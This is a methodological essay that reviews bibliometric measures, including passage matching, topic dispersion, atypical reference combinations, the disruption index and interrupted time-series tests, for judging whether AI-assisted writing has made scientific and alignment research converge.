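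In 2025, about a quarter of papers had at least one match, and the matched passages made up about 5% of the text in those papers. The rise came from more papers having a match, and the amount of matched text per matched paper changed little. Few of the matches involved a paper discussing work it cited. The number of matched pairs of papers grew from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but the number with a detected citation between them grew only from 27 to 36.

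In Doron-Arad and Mossel's controls, the rise persisted with cosine thresholds from 0.82 to 0.90, after adjustments for paper length and publisher, and without passages on technical methods. They also found almost no matches between bioinformatics papers and climate papers. This result offers limited reassurance, because even the looser rule used for that comparison required three specialised terms in common, which passages from such different fields would seldom have.

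They also tested the rule on artificial pairs. It found 81.1% of the true matches, and 99.6% of the matches it found were correct. But they made the true pairs by rearranging blocks of words within a passage, so the test shows that the rule can detect a reshuffled passage, not that it can distinguish a shared idea from shared wording.

The most useful control for separating style from content compared random passages from different bioinformatics papers. If a common style had made all passages more alike, more of these pairs should have passed the 0.84 similarity threshold over time, but there was no sustained increase. This is evidence against a strong general effect of polishing, though the threshold is so high that a moderate effect might not show. Doron-Arad and Mossel call language models a plausible contributor, not an established cause. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and boilerplate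 left in the full texts could also have added matches.

### From matched passages to matched ideas

Doron-Arad and Mossel used Anthropic's language models to check whether the matched passages expressed the same ideas. Claude Opus 5 first removed pairs without scientific content, which left 9,943 of 10,287. Claude Sonnet 5 then summarised each passage's main idea in at most 20 words, without seeing the other passage in the pair. Claude Opus 5 read only the two summaries and classed the ideas as same, similar, different or uncertain. It classed 614 pairs as the same, 155 of them from 2015–2020 and 459 from 2021–2025.

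The 5.38-fold rise is weaker evidence of converging ideas than it seems, because the models received only pairs that had already passed the text-matching rule. Suppose that in both periods 1,000 pairs of passages express the same idea, and that more uniform wording raises the share that pass the rule from 10% to 35%. The count of same-idea pairs would rise from 100 to 350 even though researchers repeated one another no more than before. The actual figures are consistent with a similar effect. Matched pairs of papers grew about 4.5-fold between 2015 and 2025, so most of the growth in same-idea pairs would have occurred even if the share of matches expressing the same idea had stayed constant.

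Short summaries can also make different claims look identical. One passage might report that a probe detects deception in small models and another that it fails in large ones, yet both could be summarized as "Probes on internal activity can help detect deception in language models." Doron-Arad and Mossel designed the classification to be conservative, but they don't report having people check the idea labels. Their manual review of 176 pairs concerned citations.

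A repeated idea may also be ordinary background knowledge. Doron-Arad and Mossel illustrate the method with two invented passages, and the method classed their ideas as the same. Both passages explain that starlight passing through a planet's atmosphere reveals what the atmosphere contains, a point any introduction to the subject would include. Two papers can repeat this and make entirely different discoveries. Doron-Arad and Mossel therefore limit their claim to ideas in passages and don't extend it to a paper's main contribution.

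The method would also be hard to apply to alignment without changes. Silva and Oduro's corpus has only 160 safety papers from 2020–2022, about a twentieth of the pool that Doron-Arad and Mossel used. At their 2025 rate of matching, a pool that small would give matches in only about 1.4% of papers. The rate might be higher in a narrow field, but a study should test this before relying on passage matches.

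### Papers closer to the centre of their topics

The same ambiguity affects a result from health informatics. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of 69,209 papers were written with a language model's help. Compared with both earlier papers and unassisted papers from the same years, the assisted papers each covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts lay closer to the centroids of those topics.

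Feng and colleagues offer two interpretations. Authors may be positioning their work more clearly within an established area, which helps readers find and assess it, or the tools may be reducing the variety of expression and making papers harder to tell apart. Under either interpretation, the research could be just as original, since a paper can use its field's standard language to present a new method or dataset. The assisted papers also cited a wider range of topics, even though their texts were more concentrated.

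As with Hao and colleagues' AI papers, the way papers were selected could also explain the result. The classifier learned from human-written and machine-rewritten abstracts, so it picks out papers with similar wording. Measuring how far rewriting moves an abstract towards the centre of its topic could test this. If the shift is as large as the gap between assisted and unassisted papers, style is enough to explain the gap. If it is much smaller, something else must differ, such as who uses the tools or which projects they use them for.

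### A procedure for alignment research

A study can begin by measuring how far polishing alone moves each indicator. It could have several models rewrite the 160 early conference papers and a similar number of forum posts from the same years. The prompts should resemble those researchers use. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, for example, collected the prompts its authors' colleagues and students usually use and applied ten of them at random to 3,000 passages. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used three strengths of prompt, from light proofreading to a full improvement of fluency, which shows whether the effect grows with the amount of editing. *Beyond Via* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids changes to data, formulas and technical terms.

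The rewrites need checking, because the test assumes that their content is unchanged. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares the embeddings, words and word pairs of the originals and rewrites. Embeddings alone are a poor check, since changing a fact barely affected the output of Adeola's model. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) also compares numerals, which appear in 68% of its abstracts, and capitalised terms, which appear in 86%. A person should read a sample too, because a model can reverse a claim without changing any number or name.

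The next step is to calculate the mean pairwise distance between two originals, *h*, between two rewrites, *r*, and between an original and the rewrite of a different paper, *m*. If a share *s* of a field's papers had been polished and nothing else had changed, the mean distance would be

(1 − *s*)²*h* + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*m* + *s*²*r*

With invented values of 0.40 for *h* and *m* and 0.36 for *r*, polishing half of the papers lowers the mean distance from 0.40 to 0.39, and polishing all of them lowers it to 0.36. If the mean distance in the real corpus fell to 0.33, polishing of this kind couldn't explain the whole fall, even if every author had done it. A study can therefore set an upper limit on the effect of style without knowing how many papers a model edited.

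Researchers should then remove as much style as possible. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that splitting an embedding into a content part and a style part didn't work well, because the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. Training an embedding model to ignore style helps only a little. After such training, Adeola's model ranked the faithful rewrite above the altered copy in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%.

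A more promising approach is to reduce each paper to a form with separate entries for its problem, method, system studied, main finding and evidence. This preserves differences that a single 20-word summary would lose. For example, the three papers on deception, flattery and awareness of testing all train a classifier on internal activity, so they would have the same entry for method but different entries for problem. Pairs for comparison should be drawn at random from the whole corpus, not only from texts that already look alike.

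The measures used for topics can also work on these forms. The Herfindahl index of methods, for example, is the chance that two random papers use the same method. If it rises from 5% to 15%, the effective number of methods falls from 20 to about 7.

A language model can fill in the forms, but it may describe different projects in the same stock terms. The rewritten sample provides a check for this, because an original and its rewrite should produce the same entries. If the forms list the same method for random pairs of rewrites more often than for the corresponding pairs of originals, writing style is still affecting the entries.

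People then need to code a subset of pairs without knowing the year. Removing dates and authors isn't enough, since a mention of GPT-2 or GPT-4 roughly dates the paper. Two coders should work separately, using the forms and the original abstracts, and researchers should calculate the coders' agreement with the model for each period. Suppose the model finds the same method in 100 of 2,000 early pairs and 200 of 2,000 late ones, but the coders confirm 90% of the early matches and 50% of the late ones. The corrected counts are 90 and 100, so the apparent doubling becomes an increase of about 11%. The coders should also review some pairs that the model called different, because the rate of missed matches may also differ between periods.

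Researchers should conclude that ideas have converged only if the forms have become more alike, the blind coding shows the same trend, and any fall in dispersion offered as support is larger than rewriting can produce. If dispersion fell but the forms stayed as varied as before, they have found convergence only in wording.

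## Citation indicators: unusual reference combinations and disruption

Polishing a paper's prose doesn't change its reference list, so citations can help detect converging ideas even where chatbots have made the writing more uniform. Researchers can score how unusual a paper's combination of references is. They can also use the disruption index to see whether later authors cite the paper without citing the work it built on. AI can still influence both indicators, because authors also use chatbots to find and choose references.

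### Scoring unusual combinations

Uzzi and colleagues devised the usual measure of atypical combinations in 2013. According to *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018), they counted how often pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of nearly 18 million research articles. A journal serves as a rough label for an area of knowledge, so a paper that cites both a machine-learning journal and a law journal combines two areas. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) applies the method separately to each calendar year:

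1. Count how many times each pair of journals appears together in a reference list.
2. Shuffle the references among the papers many times, so that each paper keeps its number of references but their combinations are random, and recount the pairs each time.
3. For each pair, calculate z = (observed − expected) / σ, where the expected count is the average over the shuffled lists and σ is the standard deviation of those counts.
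4. For each paper, collect the z-scores of all its pairs and take their median and their 10th percentile.

Suppose two journals appear together 40 times in a year, but 60 times on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 8. Their z is (40 − 60) / 8 = −2.5, so authors combine them less often than expected by chance. The median z across a paper's journal pairs describes its typical combinations, and the 10th percentile describes its most unusual ones.

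Uzzi and colleagues found that papers were most likely to be highly cited if they mixed mostly conventional combinations of references with a few unusual ones. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) reports that papers were most likely to be disruptive when even their median z-score was below 0. Researchers use the word "atypical" inconsistently. Some apply it to any pair of references with a z-score below 0, while *The geography of novel and atypical research* reserves it for papers that are both highly novel and highly conventional.

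If a field's ideas were converging, the 10th percentile should rise, because even the most unusual combinations in its papers would become more ordinary. A rise after 2022 wouldn't be enough to implicate AI. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) found that combinations of cited work were already becoming less novel in data that end in 2010.

### What else changes the scores

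Boyack and Klavans objected in 2014 that differences between disciplines and journals distort the scores, and *Co-citations in context* (2019) also argues that such differences matter. If the shuffle mixes references from all of science, two physics journals will appear together far more often in real reference lists than in shuffled ones, because physicists mostly cite physics. A routine paper in a self-contained discipline will therefore look more conventional than an equally routine paper in one that often cites other fields.

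A change in the mix of subfields could produce a false trend in alignment research, where agent foundations shrank from 17.6% to 0.6% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Suppose that 60% of agent foundations papers combine references unusually, because they draw on philosophy and economics, but only 20% of other safety papers do. The overall rate would fall from 27% to 20% even if nobody changed how they chose references. Calculating scores separately for each subfield avoids this problem.

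The 10th percentile also depends on the length of the reference list. If a paper has 20 references from 20 journals and one of them is out of place, that reference accounts for 19 of the 190 pairs, or 10%, so it can determine the 10th percentile. In a paper with 60 references, one odd reference accounts for only 3.3% of the pairs, and it would take four to reach 10%. If AI search leads authors to add more of the standard references, the 10th percentile could rise even if they still cite the same unusual sources.

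Growth in the field also makes z-scores more extreme. If a pair's expected count is 10, its σ will be about 3.2, so an observed count of 8 gives a z of −0.6. With 38 times as many papers, roughly the growth in Silva and Oduro's corpus from 2020 to 2025, the same tendency would give an observed count of 304, an expected count of 380 and a z of −3.9. The later field would seem to contain far more unusual combinations. Sampling the same number of papers from each year removes this effect.

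A very small corpus can make unusual combinations look conventional, which is a worse problem and one that equal samples don't solve. Any pair in a paper's reference list has an observed count of at least 1, because that paper contains it. If the expected count is only 0.2, the z-score is positive, and a combination that nobody else has made counts as conventional. An analyst with 160 early safety papers should therefore calculate the observed and expected counts from a much larger set, such as samples of computer science papers, and use those z-scores for the safety papers.

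### Replacing journals

Journal pairs work badly in alignment because much of the work its researchers cite is on arXiv or forums. If a database records the source of every preprint as "arXiv", a paper that cites 30 preprints has 435 pairs that are all arXiv with arXiv. The score would be the same whether the preprints were about game theory or image recognition. Large machine-learning conferences are little better, since each covers many unrelated subjects. The same work can also appear as a preprint in one reference list and as a conference paper in another. If AI assistants tend to supply one of those versions, the scores could change even when researchers cite the same work.

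Counting pairs of individual works avoids the labels, but there are too few papers for reliable counts. If 160 papers have 40 references each, they contain 124,800 pairs. If those references point to 4,000 different works, there are about 8 million possible pairs, so the average pair would occur 0.016 times.

Grouping the cited works into about 100 clusters by subject is more practical. This leaves 5,050 possible pairs, counting pairs within a cluster, and each would occur about 25 times on average. However, clustering can leave many works unassigned. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) grouped 36,113 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR into 113 clusters, based on their titles and abstracts, but 33.5% of the papers fit in none of them. If the same share of cited works had no cluster, only 44% of reference pairs would have both works in clusters.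 The unassigned works would probably include the most unusual ones, so assigning each to its nearest cluster is better than dropping it.

The choice of database also affects how many references are available. Huang chose Semantic Scholar, which indexes arXiv directly, over OpenAlex. He still matched only 77.1% of the submissions, and most of the rest were rejected papers that nobody had posted to arXiv. Citation databases mostly omit the links in forum posts, but an analyst could extract these links and assign each linked text to the same clusters. Links to an author's own earlier posts or to a site's front page would need separate treatment.

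Novelty can also be measured using concepts instead of references. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) records whether a paper is the first to connect two concepts, and treats this as complementary to journal atypicality because a paper can have either without the other. Trends in first connections can be misleading because each pair of concepts can be new only once. A list of 200 concepts allows only 19,900 pairs, so the number of first connections must eventually decline even in a healthy field.

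The analyst must also choose which years to use for the expected counts, and comparing two choices could reveal a kind of convergence that either would miss alone. Suppose that chatbots lead most alignment researchers to start citing the same area of economics after 2023. Their reference combinations look unusual compared with counts from 2020–2022, so the field seems to have widened. The same combinations look conventional compared with counts from 2025, because so many papers contain them. A large gap between the two results would suggest that researchers had moved in the same new direction.

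### What AI-assisted authors cite

The largest study of references so far found that authors who use language models cite somewhat newer and less famous work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract showed statistical signs of machine-assisted writing. They compared adopters' references before and after that date with those of authors who showed no such signs.

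Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, though this effect was not statistically significant in SSRN. The works they cited were 0.379 years younger on average and had 2.34% lower citation impact. These results are evidence against the fear that AI search will concentrate attention on famous papers, at least for the tools of 2023 and early 2024.

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, comparing readers who arrived from Bing with readers who arrived from Google. After Microsoft launched the chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, readers from Bing accessed books at a 26.3% higher rate relative to those from Google. They also opened papers that were 0.18 years younger and had fewer citations. This comparison is more convincing than the one between authors because the launch date didn't depend on any author's decision to adopt AI. But the logs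 record only which website a reader came from, not whether that reader had used the chatbot.

Kusumegi and colleagues' conclusion that AI directs researchers to a more diverse body of knowledge goes further than their measurements, which describe the average reference and not the variety among references. If every AI adopter began citing the same recent textbook, a larger share of references would be books and the average reference would be newer, but reference lists would become more alike. Feng and colleagues found a wider range of cited topics within papers, which also doesn't show that papers' reference lists differ more from one another.

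Measuring the overlap between reference lists would directly test for convergence in what papers cite. If two papers have 40 references each and 4 in common, they cite 76 different works between them, so their overlap is 4/76, or 5.3%. An analyst could compare the average overlap in random pairs of AI-assisted papers with that in random pairs of other papers from the same year and topic. Greater overlap among the AI-assisted papers would be a sign of convergence.

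The results for adopters may also not apply to alignment. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded core AI subfields from their analysis of productivity to separate the effect of the tools from the growth of AI research, and they used the same method to study references. They acknowledge that adopters chose to use the tools and that the date of adoption may depend on how much an author publishes. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this timing problem for the number of papers authors produce, but not for what they cite. Kusumegi and colleagues' data also end before the release of tools that search the literature at length and write a report with references, which could affect reference lists more than a drafting assistant does.

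### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to separate papers that replace earlier work from papers that build on it. For a given paper, it is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where

- a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references,
- b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and
- c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

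D is 1 if later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if every later paper that cites either also cites the other. With a = 6, b = 3 and c = 11, D is 3/20, or 0.15. If ten more papers cite one of the references but not the paper, c rises to 21 and D falls to 0.10, although citations to the paper have not changed.

Analysts usually count only citations from the first five years after publication. Over that period, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes and received over a hundred citations in five years, so the index does not simply measure success.

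The disruption index, D, doesn't directly measure convergence either. If a new method for interpreting neural networks made older ones obsolete and most of the field adopted it, the paper that introduced it would have a high D, but research would have become less varied. A field with ten separate traditions, each building steadily on its own earlier work, could have low scores throughout and remain diverse. Falling disruption would suggest that researchers were extending established lines of work more and replacing them less, which is only one form narrowing could take.

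Larrègue and Gingras (2026) question even that interpretation in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They point out that a paper cited only three times can have a D of 0.33 if two of the citing papers don't cite its references. In data from a recent study of ageing scientists, the countries with the highest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), far above China (26.9%). Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in Iraq and Nigeria may be replacing internationally known references with local ones. Similarly, if alignment authors start citing a forum summary instead of the older papers it summarises, the summary could score as disruptive without having changed anyone's ideas.

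### The dispute over declining disruption

Park, Leahey and Funk's 2023 paper made the index famous by reporting that it had fallen steeply across science. They analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average five-year D fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant while the total grew, so their share fell. Park and colleagues also found that titles used a less varied vocabulary over time, which they offer as evidence that doesn't depend on citations.

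Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists can explain the fall. They rewrite the index as

D = [(a − b) / (a + b)] / (1 + R), where R = c / (a + b)

The first part always lies between −1 and 1, but R has no upper limit. A larger literature contains more papers that could cite a given paper, each at most once, and more citations to that paper's references. Longer reference lists also increase the number of citations to its references. R therefore grows roughly in proportion to list length, which moves D towards 0. In the example above, R is 11/9 and D is 0.15. If R doubles, D falls to about 0.097.

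The average reference list grew from 9 works in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. Counting citations over a fixed period doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces c and a + b by similar proportions. In a regression on 3 million papers, Petersen and colleagues found that going from 5 to 50 references lowered D by about 0.06.

They later repeated the argument with better controls in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025). They compared ordinary articles in the journal PNAS with its online-only articles, which are longer and have more references but are otherwise similar, and report that the comparison supports their explanation. They also analyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that disruptiveness rose very slightly after 2005, after adjusting for the length of reference lists and other factors. But this period begins after most of the decline that Park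 and colleagues reported, so the two results are less contradictory than they look.

Adjusting for the number of references also poses a dilemma, according to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025). Longer reference lists could be a confounder, which the analyst should adjust for, or part of the process under study, in which case adjusting removes some of the effect. Both are plausible for AI. A chatbot could add ten references to a paper that the author would have written anyway, or it could lead the author into an established line of work that requires ten more references. The safest course is to report results with and without the adjustment.

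Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) make a separate critique, about missing data, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c must both be 0, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum D of 1. A software error had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the histograms in the 2023 study, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. Removing the corresponding patents made the decline in patents smaller. They also checked the originals of 100 papers that an open database listed without references, and found that 93 had them.

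Works without references can reverse a result even when they are rare. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined a finding that review articles are less disruptive than the papers they review. Removing works without references excluded 0.56% of the reviews and 2.48% of the reviewed papers. The average disruption score then fell from −0.001 to −0.006 for the reviews and from 0.018 to −0.007 for the reviewed papers, leaving the reviews with the slightly higher score.

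Park, Leahey and Funk defend their finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Using their critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, they still find a decline of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also object to the critics' open database, where about 20% of the works they could match were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and children's books, which have no references to record. The share of such material fell over time, which could explain why works without references became rarer.

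Nature published the critique on 12 August 2026 under a more cautious title, which says that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, still maintains in a statement from his university, VUB, that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. The reply appeared the same day, according to INSEAD, where Park works. The Economist reports that the two sides also disagree about whether the critics correctly reconstructed the original dataset, and considers the question unresolved.

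Both sides may be partly right. The reply's adjusted decline of 0.082 is about a fifth of the declines of 0.48 and 0.36 in the original paper. The comparison is rough because the adjusted figure combines all fields and also allows for changes in citation practices. Still, it suggests that these changes and missing references account for most of the original decline, and that a smaller decline may remain.

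*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, and many of the studies apply versions of the same index to similar databases, so the number overstates the amount of independent evidence. But some of the studies use no citation data, such as analyses of patent texts and product similarities.

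Their list includes exceptions that matter for alignment. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, so the general decline in disruption across science is a poor baseline for a young field. Another found that AI researchers' work became less disruptive after they moved to companies. If companies hired many alignment researchers after 2022, the field's average disruption could fall for that reason alone.

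### Why the index works badly on a small field

Missing references are likely to be a bigger problem in alignment than in science as a whole. If a study counts only citations within its own corpus, an early alignment paper that cites only philosophy or economics would have no recorded references, so its D would be 1 as soon as another alignment paper cited it. Later papers have more alignment work to cite, so fewer of them would get this score. Average disruption would therefore fall as the field grew, even if its research had not become less original.

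Huang tested the index on such a network, keeping only the citations between ICLR submissions. He could calculate D for just 35% of the submissions, and the scores were concentrated near 0 and near 1. Only one of the eight papers that won the conference's best-paper award in 2024 and 2025 had a score.

Using a full database removes the artificial 1s but creates many values near 0. Suppose an alignment paper cites the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and 50,000 later papers cite the Transformer paper but not the alignment paper. If a is 60 and b is 30, D is 30/50,090, or about 0.0006. If c were 110 without that reference, D would be 0.15. As alignment researchers turned to experiments on language models, more of them had reason to cite such famous papers, which would push the field's scores towards 0.

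Leaving out c gives (a − b) / (a + b), or 0.33 in both cases. Park and colleagues used this version as one of their checks. It only partly solves the problem, because longer reference lists also make it more likely that someone who cites a paper will cite one of its references too, which moves papers from a to b and lowers the score.

Huang also tested a measure that covers more papers, 62% of the submissions. It is one minus the cosine between two vectors for each paper, one based on the work that the paper builds on and the other on the work that follows it. This measure was better than D at identifying the most cited 2%, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.60. That is weak evidence that it detects disruption, since a disruption index is meant to measure something other than citation counts. Huang describes the trend from 2017 to 2025 as essentially flat, but the yearly average fell from 0.823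 in 2017 to 0.747 in 2024, more than half a standard deviation. A study of alignment therefore shouldn't assume that this measure is stable over time.

### Citation windows and AI-assisted references

The usual version of the disruption index uses five years of citations, which a paper published in January 2023 won't have until January 2028. At the end of 2026, the index therefore can't yet show whether research from the chatbot period is less disruptive. Citation databases also take time to record new papers, so the counts for the last few months of the five-year window may be too low at first.

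The baseline is also a problem, because D depends on how later researchers cite a paper. A 2020 paper is still being cited in 2025, when many researchers citing it were using chatbots. Only papers published before December 2017 have a five-year window that ended before ChatGPT's release, and few alignment papers had been published by then. With a two-year window, the windows for 2024 papers are complete at the end of 2026, and the baseline can include papers published up to November 2020. But many papers receive only a few citations in two years, so one citation more or less can change D considerably.

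AI assistance can change a, b and c even when the research stays the same. A chatbot might suggest that an author citing a paper also cite its well-known predecessors, or it might suggest only the most recent work. The table shows how the earlier example would change if this affected just two of the papers that cite it.

| | a | b | c | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 6 | 3 | 11 | 0.15 |
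| Two authors add one of its predecessors | 4 | 5 | 11 | −0.05 |
| Two authors drop all of its predecessors | 8 | 1 | 11 | 0.35 |

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cite younger work, which could lead them to omit older predecessors and so raise D. If AI search also lengthens reference lists, it would tend to raise b and c, which would lower D for papers with a positive score.

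An analyst could estimate the effect by calculating D twice for the same pre-2023 papers, once counting only later papers with signs of AI assistance and once counting only later papers without them, matched by year and topic. Because the original papers are the same in both calculations, their originality can't explain a difference in D. The difference would have to come from AI use or some other difference between the two groups of later papers.

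A study of alignment that finishes before 2028 should therefore treat disruption as a secondary indicator at most, and rely on reference combinations and the overlap between reference lists, which are available as soon as a paper appears. If it reports D, it should use citations from the whole literature, exclude papers with no recorded references and publish a, b and c separately. Readers could then see whether D fell because authors cited alignment papers differently or only because the famous papers that alignment papers reference received more citations.

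## Deciding whether the field has changed

An indicator calculated yearly gives a short series, which may already have been rising or falling before ChatGPT. To show that something new happened, the later values have to differ from the continuation of the earlier trend by more than the series normally varies. A lower value in 2025 than in 2022 isn't enough, because it may just continue an earlier decline.

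### An earlier trend and a possible break

The usual way to make this comparison is segmented regression. It fits a straight line to the period before a chosen date and allows the line to jump or change slope at that date. The version in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (2021) is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

where

- Yₜ is the indicator at time t, and T is the date of the possible break,
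- Dₜ is 0 before the break and 1 after it,
- β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the slope before the break,
- β₂ is the jump in level at the break,
- β₃ is the change in slope, so the later slope is β₁ + β₃, and
- εₜ is the variation that the lines don't explain.

Extending the earlier line past the break gives an estimate of what would have happened without the change. Suppose a field's mean pairwise distance falls by 0.002 a year from 2015 and reaches 0.386 in 2022. If it is 0.380 in 2025, the fall of 0.006 since 2022 matches the earlier trend. If it is 0.374, the field has narrowed by 0.006 more than expected, and only that extra fall needs a new explanation.

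Researchers adopted chatbots gradually, and papers take months to appear, so an effect of AI should show up mainly as a change in slope. But the slope can miss a temporary change. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) fitted the model to monthly averages from 638,937 preprint abstracts, with the break at November 2022. Use of the word "delve" rose sharply and then receded, so its estimated change in slope was negative and not significant. They therefore also extended the pre-break trend through 2023 and 2024 and averaged the gap between the observed values and that trend. A convergence study should report both the change in slope and the average gap, because a fashionable topic can rise and fade within two years.

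Many other features of style showed a clear break. In AI abstracts, the slope for syllables per word rose by 4.15 standard deviations a year, measured against the variation before the break. The grammatical nesting of sentences, which had been level or deepening, began to get shallower.

### Two and a half million papers

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found no comparable break in the variety of topics. It analysed about 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025, with computer science, mathematics and physics papers from arXiv and health and life sciences papers from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

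They took a list of terms from the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections, and calculated what share of the terms in each paper was "machine learning", "reward function" and so on. The distance between two papers is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their term shares. On the scale they used, the distance is 0 if the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. For each discipline and year, they averaged the distance over 100,000 random pairs and called the result topic diversity. Two random papers have few terms in common, so the averages are around 0.98.

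In computer science, the average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade, in an almost straight line. Between 2022 and 2025 it fell by about 0.0034, less than the 0.0056 expected at the earlier rate, so papers ended up slightly more varied than the trend predicted. Someone looking only at those years might have attributed the fall to chatbots. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the long decline to researchers concentrating on deep learning and later generative AI. Between 2015 and 2025, "fine tuning" rose from the 771st most common term to the 41st, and "language model" rose from 970th to 28th.

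The evidence that the decline slowed is weaker than the evidence that it didn't speed up. Bekkerman and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing five disciplines at once. The slowdown met that threshold in the main analysis (p = 0.009) but not when they gave more weight to the years with more precise averages (p = 0.016).

In the health and life sciences, the average distance fell faster after 2022, which was consistent with what critics of AI had predicted. Bekkerman and colleagues examined the most common terms and found that much of the similarity came from standard statements about licences, data access, conflicts of interest and authors' roles. Journals had been making these statements more uniform. Removing 105 terms associated with them, including "creative commons", "orcid" and "informed consent", eliminated most of the decline.

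This explanation is plausible, but they chose the filter after seeing the decline. Their list also includes "study design", "experimental design" and "statistical analysis", which can describe the research itself, so the filter may have removed some real similarity of method. They attribute the remaining decline to boilerplate they missed, but don't test this. In a version of the analysis based on all words, which they didn't filter, the faster decline remained significant in both disciplines. A cleaner test would keep only the main sections of each paper.

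They applied no such filter to computer science. There, "neural information processing systems", the name of a conference, rose from the 107th most common term to the 15th. Such names probably appear mostly in reference lists, and the average reference section in these papers grew from 682 to 1,261 words. Part of the decline in computer science may therefore come from authors citing the same conferences rather than studying the same topics. A study of alignment papers would have the same problem, so it should remove reference lists before comparing full texts.

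After 2022, 796 of 14,484 common words became significantly more frequent, 199 became less frequent, and 71 rose and then fell. But the variety of words within short stretches of text showed no significant break in any discipline. The number of references per paper did show one, with growth slowing in computer science, from about 2.1 extra references a year to 0.4, and speeding up in the health and life sciences. These changes affect citation indicators, because longer reference lists push the disruption index towards 0.

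### Testing for the absence of a change

When a change in slope isn't significant, there may have been no change, or the data may be too noisy to reveal it. Bekkerman and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases with a non-inferiority test, a one-sided relative of the equivalence test. The test uses the gap in 2025 between the fitted line and the extended earlier trend. In physics, the gap was +0.00045, meaning slightly more variety than expected, with a lower bound of −0.00058 at 99% confidence. The data therefore rule out an extra decline of more than 0.00058, but not a smaller one.

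They also calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the slope stayed the same than if the decline sped up. They treated a value above 3 as evidence against a faster decline and a value below 1/3 as evidence for one. The table gives the results after filtering.

| | Yearly change to 2022 | Yearly change after 2022 | Gap in 2025 | Extra decline not ruled out | Bayes factor |
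|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.00186 | −0.00113 | +0.00221 | none | 3.4 |
| Mathematics | −0.00016 | +0.00025 | +0.00124 | none | 5.2 |
| Physics | −0.00027 | −0.00012 | +0.00045 | up to 0.00058 | 5.3 |
| Health sciences | −0.00018 | −0.00066 | −0.00141 | up to 0.00298 | 0.14 |
| Life sciences | −0.00015 | −0.00052 | −0.00111 | up to 0.00441 | 0.72 |

The Bayes factors depend on how large an extra decline the analyst expects before seeing the data. Bekkerman and colleagues assumed that it would typically be about 0.001. When they assumed 0.0004, the factors for computer science and mathematics dropped to 1.9 and 2.5. When they assumed 0.005, the factors rose to 14 and 24, because the data fit a large extra decline much worse than a small one.

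The health sciences are an exception to the study's general conclusion. Their Bayes factor of 0.14 means that the data are about seven times as likely if the decline sped up than if it did not. This evidence disappears without the 2025 data. But with the break at 2023 instead of 2022, the faster decline becomes significant (p = 0.002). Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of biomedical publishing. However, a real effect of chatbots would also have reached journals late, so the delay is no reason to dismiss the result. Only two years of data follow a 2023 break, so it is too early to say whether papers in the health sciences have converged. For the life sciences, the evidence is inconclusive.

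All these tests assume that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. A discipline can't converge on deep learning indefinitely, so the decline in computer science might have levelled off on its own after 2022. If so, AI tools could have helped keep it going at 61% of its earlier rate, yet the regression would show only a slowdown.

Bekkerman and colleagues also tested for a break in each year from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. None of the 25 tests was significant. This is reassuring, because a method that found breaks in those years couldn't be trusted to identify one in 2022.

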